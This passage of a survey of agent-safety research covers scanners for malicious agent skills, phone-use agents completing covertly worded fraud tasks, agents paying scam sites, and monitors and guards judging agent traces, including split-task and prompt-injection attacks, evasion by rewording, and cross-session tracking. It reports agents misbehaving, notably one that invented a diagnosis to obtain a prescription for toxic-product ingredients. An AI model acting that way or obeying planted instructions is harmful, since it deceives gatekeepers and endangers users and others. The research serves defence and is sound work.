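A language model can read the whole package instead. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested this on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. They then gave the same system additional evidence: alerts from pattern-matching rules, a record of the skill running in a sandbox, or both.

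| Evidence | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| The skill's files | 54 of 80 (68%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| Files and rule alerts | 28 (35%) | 3 (5%) |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 (79%) | 5 (8%) |
| All three | 68 (85%) | 5 (8%) |

The sandbox record improved the results most, but running the skill may not be the only reason. Claude Opus 4.8 operated the sandbox under instructions to skip anything unsafe and note what it skipped. Its notes gave the system a second model's reading of the skill, which might have helped even if nothing had run. Malicious skills were also far more common in this evaluation than in any registry. If 1 percent of skills were malicious, about nine in ten flags would be wrong at the same error rates.

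Analysing the instructions and code can reveal functions that the description omits. The simplest tools search for known patterns. Without a language model, Cisco's skill scanner caught 91 percent of the malicious skills in the same test but flagged 55 percent of the benign ones. A set of general malware rules had the same recall and flagged 82 percent of the benign skills. These rules raised more alerts on the average benign skill than on the average malicious one, perhaps because legitimate tools also download software and use credentials. Adding a small language model to Cisco's scanner lowered its recall to 85 percent and raised its false positive rate to 67 percent.

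More structured analysis did better. Wu, Li and Liu gave Claude Opus 4.6 each skill along with their comparison of its declared and actual capabilities, and added a rule that flagged serious threats even if the model called the skill safe. This method caught 93 percent of the malicious skills, with a false-positive rate of 2.2 percent. However, the researchers had generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills in the test. The method caught 64 percent of the 44 real ones, compared with 32 percent for the same model without the comparison or the rule.

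Analyzing skills without running them can cover an entire registry, but it can't show whether a suspicious step ever happens. It also misses code that a skill downloads later. Reviewers confirmed only 400 of the 620 skills that *MalSkills* flagged, partly because ordinary installation steps looked like attacks.

Running a skill gives direct evidence of what it does. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a program that infers what a skill is supposed to do, then sets tasks in an environment containing fake passwords and private files. An agent attempts each task with and without the skill, from the same starting point, which helps separate what the skill caused from what the agent would have done anyway. The program reports an effect only if it can trace the effect to the skill's contents, the effect was absent from the run without the skill, and the skill's description didn't authorise it.

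Time is the main obstacle. Truong-Le and colleagues allowed up to five minutes for each sandbox run. At that rate, a single machine could need 226 days to run every skill listed on ClawHub in June. Liu and colleagues finished their study in about 72 hours on a large server, but they ran only the 4 percent of skills that had already matched a suspicious pattern.

A run also shows only what happens under the conditions the tester sets up. A skill may do harm only when a particular file or account is present, or on a particular date. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) addresses part of this problem by choosing tasks to suit each skill. For a file organiser that might look for passwords, it puts a fake password file in the folder and asks the agent to tidy up. It was tested on only 50 malicious and 50 benign skills, so its performance on a whole registry is uncertain.

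### Why plain-language instructions are hard to analyse

Koc and colleagues found code files in only 10 percent of the ClawHub skills they examined. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 84 percent of the flaws were in SKILL.md and 8.5 percent were in executable code, so a scanner that checks only code would miss most of the flaws.

Code follows fixed rules, so a program can often trace a value from a file to the server that receives it. Instructions in ordinary language have no such rules, and two sentences with few words in common can tell an agent to do the same thing. The effect of an instruction also depends on the agent. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) tested three models on 49 tasks and found that the models differed in what they did after reading a skill. A mismatch that causes problems for one agent may therefore have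 no effect on another.

Zhao and colleagues found a presentation-editing skill that combined its instructions with a script to steal files. The instructions told the agent to finish by running a backup script on the edited file, which sounds routine. The script uploaded any file it received to an outside server, as a legitimate sharing tool might. The researchers could recognize the theft only by reading the instructions and the script together.

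Their scanner, SCS, translates instructions into a small set of program-like operations. An instruction to read a file and send it to a website becomes:

v₀ = read_file(path)

http_post(address, v₀)

Because the second line uses v₀, SCS can detect that the file's contents leave the computer. It connects these operations to the skill's code and applies fixed security rules to the result. On 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, average recall was 95 percent and precision 80 percent, which implies that SCS flagged nearly a quarter of the benign skills.

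The translation still depends on a language model. The model correctly translated over 92 percent of the steps that people had annotated, but at 92 percent per step, it would translate a ten-step skill without errors only about 43 percent of the time, if the errors were independent. Some instructions, such as an order not to tell the user something, also have no obvious equivalent among the operations.

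### What ClawHub checks

When Koc and colleagues, from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, studied ClawHub in May 2026, the registry used three scanners. VirusTotal runs many antivirus engines on the files, a static scanner looks for dangerous patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses the instructions and the access they require. At least one scanner flagged 53 percent of the skills, but for 82 percent of those, only one did. VirusTotal flagged 73 percent of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7 percent. SkillSpector was much more likely to flag skills with broad or poorly disclosed powers, which ClawHub usually labelled suspicious.

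Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with two human reviewers on 180 skills. Estimated recall ranged from 22 percent for the weakest scanner to 61 percent for the best. The reviewers flagged anything that deserved a closer look, so recall on outright malware could be higher.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, part of ClawHub's documentation, now states that audits mainly check whether a skill's name, summary, metadata, requested authority and contents match what users would reasonably expect. A skill can have powerful capabilities if its publisher discloses them and they suit its purpose. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, judges this using the results of the other scanners, which now include one from Tencent. The registry rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because Tencent's scanner can't yet inspect them.

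When OpenClaw introduced VirusTotal scanning, it said it would block downloads of skills flagged as malicious and put a warning on suspicious ones. It also said that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. *MalSkills* supports this, having found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that already had security checks.

An accurate description doesn't make a skill harmless either. Koc and colleagues describe a browser skill that openly advertised ways to get past websites' bot checks. ClawHub judged it malicious, although the person installing it might get exactly what the description promised. Comparing the description with the behaviour could have found no mismatch, so the registry also needed a rule about what skills may do to other people.

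## Whether agents recognise a harmful task described neutrally

Once an agent has its tools, the first check on a harmful task is the agent's own refusal, which needs no external monitor and can come before any harm. But refusal helps against neutral labels only if the agent responds to a task's purpose and not just its wording. An agent that reacts only to alarming words might refuse to send a threat, then carry out a fraud because the user described it as posting a comment.

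The largest study of phone-use agents compares kinds of misuse that differ in how obvious the harm is from the request. The cleanest test would instead give an agent the same harmful task in both blunt and neutral wording.

### Misuse through ordinary phone apps

A phone-use agent looks at screenshots of a phone and taps, types and swipes as its owner would. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested nine models in this role. They counted a task as misuse if completing it would break one of six Chinese laws and regulations, so they judged tasks by their effects. They built the tasks as follows:

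1. They took 144 cases of real violations from 34 official sources and recorded which rule each case broke.
2. They filled in missing details by hand, such as the text of a message. They had tried using a language model for this, but 71 of its 100 outputs were unusable because it refused.
3. A language model combined the cases with functions of 27 popular apps, and people kept 1,381 of the resulting 2,400 tasks.

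In the overt tasks, which were harassment and drug-related purchases, the instruction itself named an insult, a threat or a controlled substance. The covert tasks covered fraud, fake reviews and traffic, false information, and posts meant to stir up anxiety or hostility. Their instructions described everyday operations such as sending a message or writing a review, and the harm came from the content and intent. A few actions, such as reporting a rival's posts, became harmful only through repetition.

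In the first-step test, each agent received an instruction and a picture of the phone's home screen, and either refused or began. Five agents then attempted 50 of the tasks on a real phone. A person approved every action and blocked the final harmful one, such as tapping "send", but still counted the task as completed. In a separate test, the researchers asked agents only to judge whether 144 of the tasks were harmful.

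| Agent's model | Refused at first step | Refused in live run | Completed live run | Judged harmful when asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 76% | 6% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | – | – | – |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 8% | 20% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 14% | 86% | – |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2% | – | – | 93% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 96% | 60% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 78% | 69% |
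| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0% | – | – | 65% |

Most commercial agents refused overt tasks, such as harassment, more often than covert ones, such as fraud. At the first step, Gemini refused 7.2 percent of harassment tasks and 1.4 percent of fraud tasks, and Seed refused 11.5 and 2.8 percent. Claude refused 32.4 percent of harassment tasks and 5.9 percent of false-information tasks. GPT-5.4 did better on covert tasks, refusing 41.7 percent of fraud tasks, compared with 51.3 percent of harassment tasks. Both figures are above its overall refusal rate, so it must have refused the other categories less often on average.

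Sun and colleagues correctly conclude that commercial agents other than GPT-5.4 largely miss covert tasks, but those agents also missed most of the overt tasks. Gemini went ahead with about 93 percent of the overt harassment tasks, so blunt wording made refusals more likely but still rare. The overt and covert tasks also involve different offences. Developers may have trained their models harder against abuse than against scams, so some of the difference may come from the topic rather than the wording.

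The covert tasks include advocating against marriage and flaunting wealth. These break Chinese content rules, but a model trained elsewhere might treat them as ordinary speech. That could also lower the refusal rate for some categories, though it can't explain the results for fraud.

The small open models never refused a task. GUI-Owl averaged 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 for a person, and it runs on a single consumer graphics card. Someone who runs it at home also controls its instructions and outputs, so no provider can add a refusal.

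### Refusing partway through

GPT-5.4 refused 38 percent of tasks at the first step and 76 percent in live runs. The live runs used far fewer tasks, but the choice of tasks probably isn't the main reason for the increase. The researchers also tested the same five agents on the same 50 tasks using recorded screenshots, ending each run as soon as the agent departed from the recorded route. Their agreement statistics imply roughly 35 refusals with the recordings, compared with 55 in the live runs.

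Testing only the first step understates how often agents refuse, because an agent in a live run sees more of what it is doing and has more chances to stop. But a late refusal is less useful when the task consists of repeated actions, such as posting comments, because the agent may already have completed several of them.

### Judging a task and doing it

Agents recognised far more of the harmful tasks than they refused. Qwen3.5-Plus judged 93 percent harmful when asked but refused only 2 percent at the first step. The small open models recognised 60 to 69 percent and refused none. They judged none of the 144 benign tasks in the same test harmful, so they weren't calling everything harmful. GPT-5.4 judged 9 percent of the benign tasks harmful, and Seed judged 15 percent harmful.

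A detector that read only the instruction, without a screenshot, missed at most 3.5 percent of the misuse tasks, so the covert tasks were not very well hidden. "Covert" in this study means that the operation looked ordinary, though the full instruction usually revealed its purpose. The agents were already failing on these easier tasks, and a request that concealed its purpose would presumably be harder to refuse.

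Sun and colleagues looked for a cause inside two of the open models. They identified neurons, the computing units of the network, that were more active on harmful questions than on harmless ones. With the same screenshot, these neurons were much less active when the model had to carry out a misuse task than when it had to judge one. However, the request for a judgement contained the word "harmful", and the comparison didn't include judgements of benign tasks, so the word may account for part of the difference.

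Their second experiment is better evidence. When they artificially raised the activity of these neurons, GUI-Owl refused 63 to 65 percent of the misuse tasks, up from none, and its success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The model could evidently refuse such tasks, but an instruction to act didn't normally trigger a refusal. The researchers suggest that later training on phone tasks may have weakened the models' safety training, or that safety training based on questions and answers doesn't carry over well to operating a screen.

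Prompting an agent to think about harm can also help. When Seed had to reflect on whether its output was harmful, its refusal rate in the recorded tasks rose from 8 to 95 percent, but each task took about 2.7 times as long. A general safety reminder raised the rate only to 28 percent and had no effect on the small open models.

### Noticing a scam and paying anyway

An agent can also notice a problem during a task and continue. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ScamWorld*, where the victim would be the agent's own user. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, added 53 legitimate sites, and gave agents ordinary requests such as booking a rental. Each scam site displayed a sign of the fraud before the final step. For example, one rental site's terms said that the deposit would not count towards the rent. All payments were simulated.

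Across six recent models, agents took the final step in 492 of 2,262 runs on scam sites. The rate ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 220 of the 492 runs, the agent had mentioned a risk specific to that website before going ahead.

Whether a concern led the agent to stop depended heavily on what the site requested. After raising a concern, agents still proceeded in 328 of 1,433 runs involving payments (23 percent), but in only 3 of 360 runs involving passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the language and where the warning sign appeared. Agents may be more tolerant of payments because honest businesses also charge deposits and fees, while few have reason to ask for a wallet's recovery phrase.

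Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request, sometimes treating a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee. Many that stopped said the user had not agreed to the website's terms. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions. An agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its decision, but these cases show that noticing the relevant fact doesn't determine what an agent will do.

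The agents were much better at identifying scams when asked directly whether a site was legitimate. They identified 97 percent of the scams, including 95 percent of the sites that had previously deceived them. The question may have prompted them to look for signs they hadn't considered before, so this result doesn't prove they knew about the fraud when they paid.

In a test with three of the models, adding one sentence to the request to warn that some websites may be scams reduced the deception rate by 24 percentage points and completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed almost nothing, which suggests that they weren't paying merely because they thought the exercise was a game.

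Some successful stops may also have depended on how the site looked. In 817 of the 1,700 runs where an agent stopped and reported a suspicious site, it did so before the decisive evidence was on the screen. The agents completed at least 94 percent of tasks on the legitimate sites, so their early suspicions were informative. But a more convincing scam site might not look suspicious, and an agent that had learned to stop based on appearance would then have to recognise the scam from the terms of the transaction.

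### When the interface hides the context

Some of these failures may lie in the interface, since an agent can only act on the information it has. *Claude Coke*, a NeurIPS 2026 position paper from ETH Zurich, examines this possibility as part of a three-phase simulation. In the first phase, agents run small businesses in a supply chain, and ordinary coordination failures push many of them into losses. The second phase tests which tools an agent uses to recover the money when some are harmful, such as dealings on the dark web. In the third, a browser agent reaches a simulated checkout whose interface leaves out the illicit context of the purchase.

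Completing that checkout doesn't show that an agent would knowingly buy illegal goods, since a person who saw only the same page might also click "buy". It does show that refusals are a weak safeguard when one part of a system chooses the supplier and another makes the payment, because the part making the payment may not have the information that the first part had. Running the same checkout with the context visible would help show whether missing information is the main problem. If agents still paid, a more informative page would not be enough.

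A simulation suits such comparisons because the researchers can change one condition and repeat the run. It can also show that financial losses alter an agent's choice of tools under the conditions they set, but not how often real businesses run by agents would lose money, find an illicit supplier and receive the goods. The researchers repeated their experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models. Two were "abliterated", or altered to suppress refusals, so their results shouldn't count as evidence about the safety training of ordinary models.

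Missing information does not explain many of the other failures well. The scam websites showed the warning sign before the final step, and hiding the web address made little difference to how often agents were deceived. The agents also rarely looked for more information, visiting an About, terms, reviews or contact page after the warning sign appeared in only 13 of the 492 deceived runs. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

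*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes an agent that selected a machine gun for $11,995 on a weapons retailer's website and reached the checkout without raising any concern about the item. It hesitated only over entering payment details. The purchase may have been legal for some buyers, so asking about the buyer's eligibility might have been more appropriate than refusing, but the agent didn't ask.

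In another case, Sun and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to buy a combination of products that could produce a toxic substance. One product required a prescription, so the agent invented a diagnosis, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order. The user hadn't told it to lie. The prescription requirement was a safeguard that showed the product was restricted, but the agent treated it as a routine step in the purchase.

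## Judging an agent's actions within one run

A useful monitor has to flag the right runs at the right moment. The shopping agent that lied to a doctor took many steps before it paid. A monitor reading the trace could have stopped it when the user made the request, when the agent invented a diagnosis, or at the checkout. There was less evidence of harm at the time of the request, and a flag after the payment would have come too late.

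Pramod and colleagues tested both abilities on split-task attacks, in which the user is the source of the harm, and on prompt injection attacks. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it as if the user had written it.

### Four monitors

The main monitors in the study differed in what they saw, when they gave a score and what question they answered.

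| Monitor | Sees | Scores | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's latest message | Each agent message | How harmful is the agent's action? |
| Content-framed sequential | The conversation so far | Every message | How malicious is the overall intention of the tasks? |
| Action-framed sequential | The conversation so far | Each agent message | How malicious is the agent's current action? |
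| Extract-and-evaluate | The first request, plus quotes that another model call picked from the conversation | Each agent message | How suspicious is the agent? |

The researchers also instructed the action-framed sequential monitor to use the requests and tool results only as context for the agent's action. They tested 17 configurations in all, of which 14 were prompts for general-purpose models and three were guard models.

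### The harm window

To score timing, the researchers defined a harm window for each harmful trace:

W = [E, O_exec]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself. O_exec is the first tool call once the agent has committed to the attacker's overall goal, and this call normally achieves that goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between E and O_exec, inclusive.

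One of their traces has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The user wants to steal a company's financial data, but makes the requests one at a time and mixes them with harmless ones.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Says it will look for information about the employee portal | Early |
| 14 | Drafts an email meant to trick employees | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email | In the window |
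| 51 | Logs in to the portal with a stolen password | In the window |
| 67 | Says it will send the data to an outsider | In the window |
| 68 | Sends the data | In the window |
| 71 | Reports that it has finished | Late |

The window runs from message 25 to message 68. The draft at message 14 falls outside it because nobody has received the draft yet. This window is unusually long, as the median length is 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for planted instructions.

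The monitor gets the same credit for a flag at message 67 as for one at message 25, although by message 67 the agent has stolen passwords and broken into the portal. Credit therefore means that the monitor could have prevented the final theft, but not necessarily the earlier harm.

The start of the window is also a matter of judgement. Claude Opus 5 chose it for the split tasks, without seeing the goal or where the original dataset had placed the harm. When a GPT model labelled 40 of the traces under the same instructions, it chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all.

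### Results on the two attacks

The benchmark has 6,219 traces. The researchers took tasks and partial runs from existing datasets, and a single model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, wrote the rest, including the tool results. It includes 582 harmful split tasks, each in a plain version and a version with harmless requests mixed in, and 583 harmless tasks for comparison. Another 2,828 traces contain a planted instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 and ignores in 947. The remaining 1,644 are split tasks that the agent eventually refuses.

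With Gemma as the monitor, the AUCs were:

| Monitor | Split tasks | Planted instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single-message | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Content-framed sequential | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Action-framed sequential | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 0.990 |

On split tasks, the choice between content and action made almost no difference. The user wanted something harmful and the agent did it, so both the requests and the actions contained evidence.

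On planted instructions, the content-framed monitor did little better than guessing. Every trace in this test contains a malicious instruction, and a trace counts as harmful only if the agent obeys it. The monitor detected the instruction and gave 63 percent of the harmless traces the maximum score of 10, because its question wasn't about whether the agent obeyed. Results were similar for nine other models, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.71 for the content-framed monitor and between 0.81 and 0.99 for the action-framed version.

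The content-framed monitor may therefore still detect planted instructions despite its AUC of 0.521. An operator looking for poisoned emails might want all of those flags, and the monitor would probably score much better if the harmless traces contained no attack. The result favours judging actions when the harmful words come from someone other than the user and the operator needs to know whether the agent acted on them. It gives no reason to prefer action framing when the harmful words come from the user.

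The single-message monitor's 0.904 on split tasks is surprisingly high, since splitting is supposed to make each part look harmless. The requests may look harmless, but some of the agent's steps are suspicious even without context, such as logging in with someone else's password. Gemma also had the overall goal when it wrote the agent's messages, and it sometimes wrote steps toward that goal before the user asked for them. Hiding the goal made almost no difference in a check on 50 traces, though real agents might still behave less obviously.

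Seeing the whole conversation still helped with split tasks. For each of the nine models, the content-framed sequential monitor beat the single-message monitor by 0.033 to 0.089. Mixing harmless requests into the harmful ones changed Gemma's AUCs by at most 0.012. A harmful task spread over several separate sessions would be harder to detect, because no single trace would contain all of it.

Asking the monitor to reason at length did not improve detection enough to justify the extra text. The researchers tested this with four content-framed prompts from earlier work. With Gemma, the monitor wrote about 50 to 80 times as much text, and AUC on split tasks rose by 0.013 to 0.036. With another model, Qwen3.6 27B, AUC fell for all four prompts.

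### Early flags

The next table accounts for when a flag arrives, which AUC does not measure. It uses thresholds at which Gemma flagged no more than 10 percent of harmless traces.

| Monitor | Split tasks flagged | Flagged in the window | Planted instructions flagged | Flagged in the window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-message | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Content-framed sequential | 95.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
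| Action-framed sequential | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The content-framed monitor has no results for planted instructions because it had no threshold that met the limit.

Even the best monitor here placed its first flag inside the window on only about half of the split tasks. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the threshold that gave the best timing on the traces they were scoring. When they fixed thresholds in advance using a separate set of harmless traces, extract-and-evaluate fell to 38 percent, and the action-framed sequential monitor fell to 21 percent, below the single-message monitor's 33 percent.

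Nearly all of the badly timed flags were early. The content-framed monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which earns no credit. When the researchers counted only its scores on agent messages, its share in the window rose from 17 to 41 percent, close to the action-framed monitor's 43 percent. So on split tasks, most of action framing's apparent timing advantage comes from a difference of one message.

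Many early flags were also reasonable. The researchers examined 21 that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for a target's passwords. Two were on already harmful steps that the label had marked too late, and one was a mistake. Stopping the agent at the draft would prevent the whole theft. But a company training its staff to recognise phishing might ask for the same draft, so an operator who blocks such drafts will also stop some legitimate work.

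### When the agent refuses

A refusal gives a cleaner test of whether a monitor responds to what the agent does. The researchers took 548 harmful split-task traces and made three versions of each, with the agent refusing at a different point in each version. In the earliest, it refuses when it would otherwise have committed to its first harmful action. The user has asked for something harmful, but the agent hasn't done it, so any flag counts as a false positive.

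The thresholds kept false positives on ordinary harmless traces within 10 percent. On the earliest refusals, action-framed monitors still flagged 28 to 48 percent of runs with most models. The content-framed sequential monitor flagged 82 to 99 percent with the nine models that had a usable threshold.

The content-framed monitor even treated the refusal as evidence of harm, giving it an average score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 with all but the smallest model. An agent that refuses usually explains why, for example by saying that the requests appear to enable fraud, and a monitor judging the intention of the requests treats that explanation as confirmation of harmful intent. A high score is sensible when the monitor is judging the requests, but it makes a refusal look much like compliance.

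Action framing largely fixed this problem. With every model except the smallest, the single-message and action-framed sequential monitors flagged at most 1 percent of the refusal messages. In another set of 582 pairs, the two conversations in each pair were identical until the end, where the agent took the final harmful step in one and refused it in the other. With Gemma, the action-framed sequential monitor scored compliance higher than refusal in 561 pairs and equally in the other 21.

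The false positives from these two monitors came from earlier in the run. Pramod and colleagues describe the test as showing whether a monitor responds to the agent's actions or to how harmful the content sounds, but the test can't fully separate the two. If the agent in the phishing example had refused at message 25, the trace would still contain the phishing email it wrote at message 14. A monitor that flagged that email would be reacting to something the agent did, even though nobody received the email. The content-framed monitor clearly reacts to words, but the evidence that the action-framed one does too is weaker.

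### Changing the words but not the actions

Two smaller experiments tested how much the monitors depended on revealing language. In one, the researchers hid the user's stated intentions in 50 harmful split tasks, and the content-framed sequential monitor's recall barely changed, from 70 to 72 percent. When they also hid the agent's explanations of what it was doing, recall rose to 84 percent. The monitor evidently didn't need these statements to detect harm. However, the researchers give no false-positive rate for harmless traces altered in the same way, so the rise may mean only that the monitor is more likely to flag text with parts missing.

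In the other experiment, a language model reworded the text of 80 traces that a monitor had caught, leaving the agent's harmful actions unchanged. At a threshold of 5 out of 10, 7 of the 80 reworded traces got past the content-framed monitor and 2 got past the action-framed one. Neutral wording alone therefore rarely hid a harmful run from either monitor.

An attacker who can also choose different actions has more ways to avoid detection. Pramod and colleagues contrast their result with *SLEIGHT-Bench*, in which the agent itself is the adversary. There, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 failed to catch 20 of the 40 attacks in any of ten trials, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

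### Guard models and their lists of harms

The guard models did well on split tasks but much worse on planted instructions.

| Guard | AUC, split tasks | Recall, split tasks | AUC, planted instructions | Recall, planted instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 0.913 | 83% | 0.803 | 49% |
| Llama Guard 4, the benchmark's categories | 0.928 | 90% | 0.802 | 52% |
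| Qwen3Guard | 0.897 | 69% | 0.634 | 24% |

The guards had categories for content that split tasks often involve, but none for obeying a planted instruction, which may ask for something as ordinary as a payment. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with the benchmark's own policy helped slightly with split tasks and not at all with planted instructions. That policy apparently had no category for obeying planted instructions either, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding one would have helped.

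In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven guards and 13 general-purpose models on a wider range of problems. They started with traces in which an agent had completed a task correctly, then altered each one to introduce one of 12 risks and cut it off at that point. The risks included planted instructions, leaked passwords and invented tools. The final test set had about 90 traces for each risk.

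When the models had to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", guards and general models made opposite mistakes. A guard based on Llama 3 flagged 2.5 percent of the safe traces and fewer than 20 percent of the unsafe ones. Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model, flagged all of the safe traces and 99 percent of the unsafe ones. Guessing would average 50 percent accuracy across the two classes. The best model averaged 59 percent, or 63 percent when the prompt defined the risks.

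Some models did considerably better when given more specific choices. Qwen3-14B, asked to label each trace as safe or assign it to one of four broad groups of risk, classified 83 percent of the unsafe traces correctly and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the safe ones. Others did badly, including a small Llama model that classified none of the safe traces correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude that general models consistently outperform guards. But their four-group results include no specialised guard, and neither kind of model did much better than guessing on the simpler question.

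One of the 12 risks is a tool whose description contradicts its name, such as a tool called "delete_user" that is described as adding a user. Qwen3-14B assigned 61 percent of these cases to the right broad group, but only 5 percent to the right risk when it had to choose among all 12. A model that can spot a leaked password in a trace may therefore still miss a misleading label.

The two studies also disagree about why guards struggle. Chen and colleagues found that a model's performance correlated strongly with its ability to handle structured data (about 0.8) and hardly at all with its resistance to attempts to bypass its safety training (0.05). They infer that guards have trouble reading tool calls, which are full of nested fields. Pramod and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what the guards look for, because presenting each message in a trace as its own turn changed AUC by at most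 0.019. However, separating the messages doesn't make the tool calls inside them easier to read, so both explanations could be partly right.

### A guard trained on traces

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guard trained on whole traces. The guard marks a trace unsafe if the agent acts unsafely at any step, even if the final answer looks harmless. A separate version classifies unsafe traces by where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could result.

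In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The user has three contacts with that name, and the agent picks a coworker without asking. Nothing in the conversation is offensive or illegal, so a guard that looks for harmful content has nothing to flag. AgentDoG has a category for actions that the agent should have confirmed first.

The researchers generated over 100,000 synthetic traces and kept about half for training after quality checks. They compared recall on three sets of complete traces.

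| Model | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| The same model before this training | 62% | 33% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 74% | 98% |

Training on traces made a large difference. AgentDoG, a small model trained this way, nearly matched or slightly exceeded the recall of a much larger general model. It also raised fewer false alarms on ATBench, where the reported precision implies that it flagged about 10 percent of the safe traces, compared with about 18 percent for GPT-5.2.

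ATBench is the least independent of the three tests because the researchers built it with the same process as AgentDoG's training data, though with different tools. On R-Judge, which other researchers built, Gemini 3 Flash was 95 percent accurate and AgentDoG was 92 percent accurate.

The older guards' recall on ATBench also seems to understate how well they can detect harm. Llama Guard 4 flagged no safe traces there, which suggests a very strict threshold. When Pramod and colleagues instead used the guard's estimated probability of harm and chose a threshold that allowed some false positives, its recall was much higher, though on different traces. ATBench also counts wasteful or badly planned actions as unsafe, and Llama Guard was not designed to catch those.

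AgentDoG still works from a list of categories, which had to be expanded within months. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) explains that the original categories no longer covered the risks of newer kinds of agent. It keeps the three questions about source, failure and harm, and adds categories such as bypassing an approval step in OpenClaw or damaging a user's files in a coding tool. This makes the guard easier to extend, but somebody has to recognise a new kind of harm before adding it. Another approach is to supply the rules when the guard is used. *UniGuard* (2026) describes DynaBench, a benchmark that tests whether guards can follow a policy supplied this way.

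High accuracy on complete traces doesn't show that a guard would act in time. *ATBench* (2026) gives each finished trace a single verdict and doesn't label individual steps. AgentDoG 1.5 can check an OpenClaw agent's trace just before the user receives the final response, but by then the agent may already have sent an email or made a payment. *ToolSafe*, by Mou, Xue and colleagues, describes a guard that judges each tool call before the agent executes it, early enough to stop the payment.

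## Tracking what one user accumulates across sessions

A guard that checks every tool call can stop a payment, but it still evaluates the call within a single session, meaning one conversation or agent run. A user can split a task over several sessions so that none of them contains all of it. The agent can start each new session with no memory of the earlier ones, but the user still has everything it produced.

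Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that catching misuse spread across sessions takes a stateful monitor, which keeps information from a user's earlier sessions. One of their examples is a scheme to get remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked a language model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, much as honest applicants do. A monitor without information from earlier sessions could have caught them only by flagging job applications in general.

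Refusals have the same weakness. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, phishing and making an incendiary device. On average, the models supplied at least half of what the task required in 19 percent of runs when one prompt contained the whole task, 26 percent when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and 37 percent when each part had its own session. Splitting the task made little difference with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

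### Keeping the most suspicious messages

The simplest memory holds a user's last few dozen messages. It fails if the user sends enough harmless messages to push the relevant ones out. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's messages, choosing those that a guard model had scored as most harmful, however old they were. A language model then read these messages together and judged the user.

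They tested this buffer on simulated users with between 10 and 400 messages. Harmful messages were fragments of questions that leading models refuse to answer, and harmless ones were fragments of questions that those models answer. With a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on similar fragments, AUC rose from 0.76 for single messages to 0.79 for users. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Recognising a pattern across messages probably takes more reasoning than scoring one message, which would explain why the larger model gained more.

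At thresholds that caught 90 percent of the harmful cases, only 13 to 19 percent of the buffer's flags were correct. Judging each message alone had a precision of 0.3 percent when one message in 1,000 was harmful. The buffer's figure seems to count users and the other figure seems to count messages, so some of the buffer's advantage comes from the change of unit.

Showing a monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were just given more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

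### How Magnet adds up capabilities

A buffer has to guess which messages will matter later. The first component of an attack may look so ordinary that the buffer drops it before the second arrives. Magnet avoids the guess by recording which components a user has obtained from a fixed list. Isak and Dressman call each component a capability, meaning something a session produced that the user could combine with other pieces into a harmful whole. The method has four steps:

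1. Experts choose the attacks to watch for and list the capabilities that each one requires.
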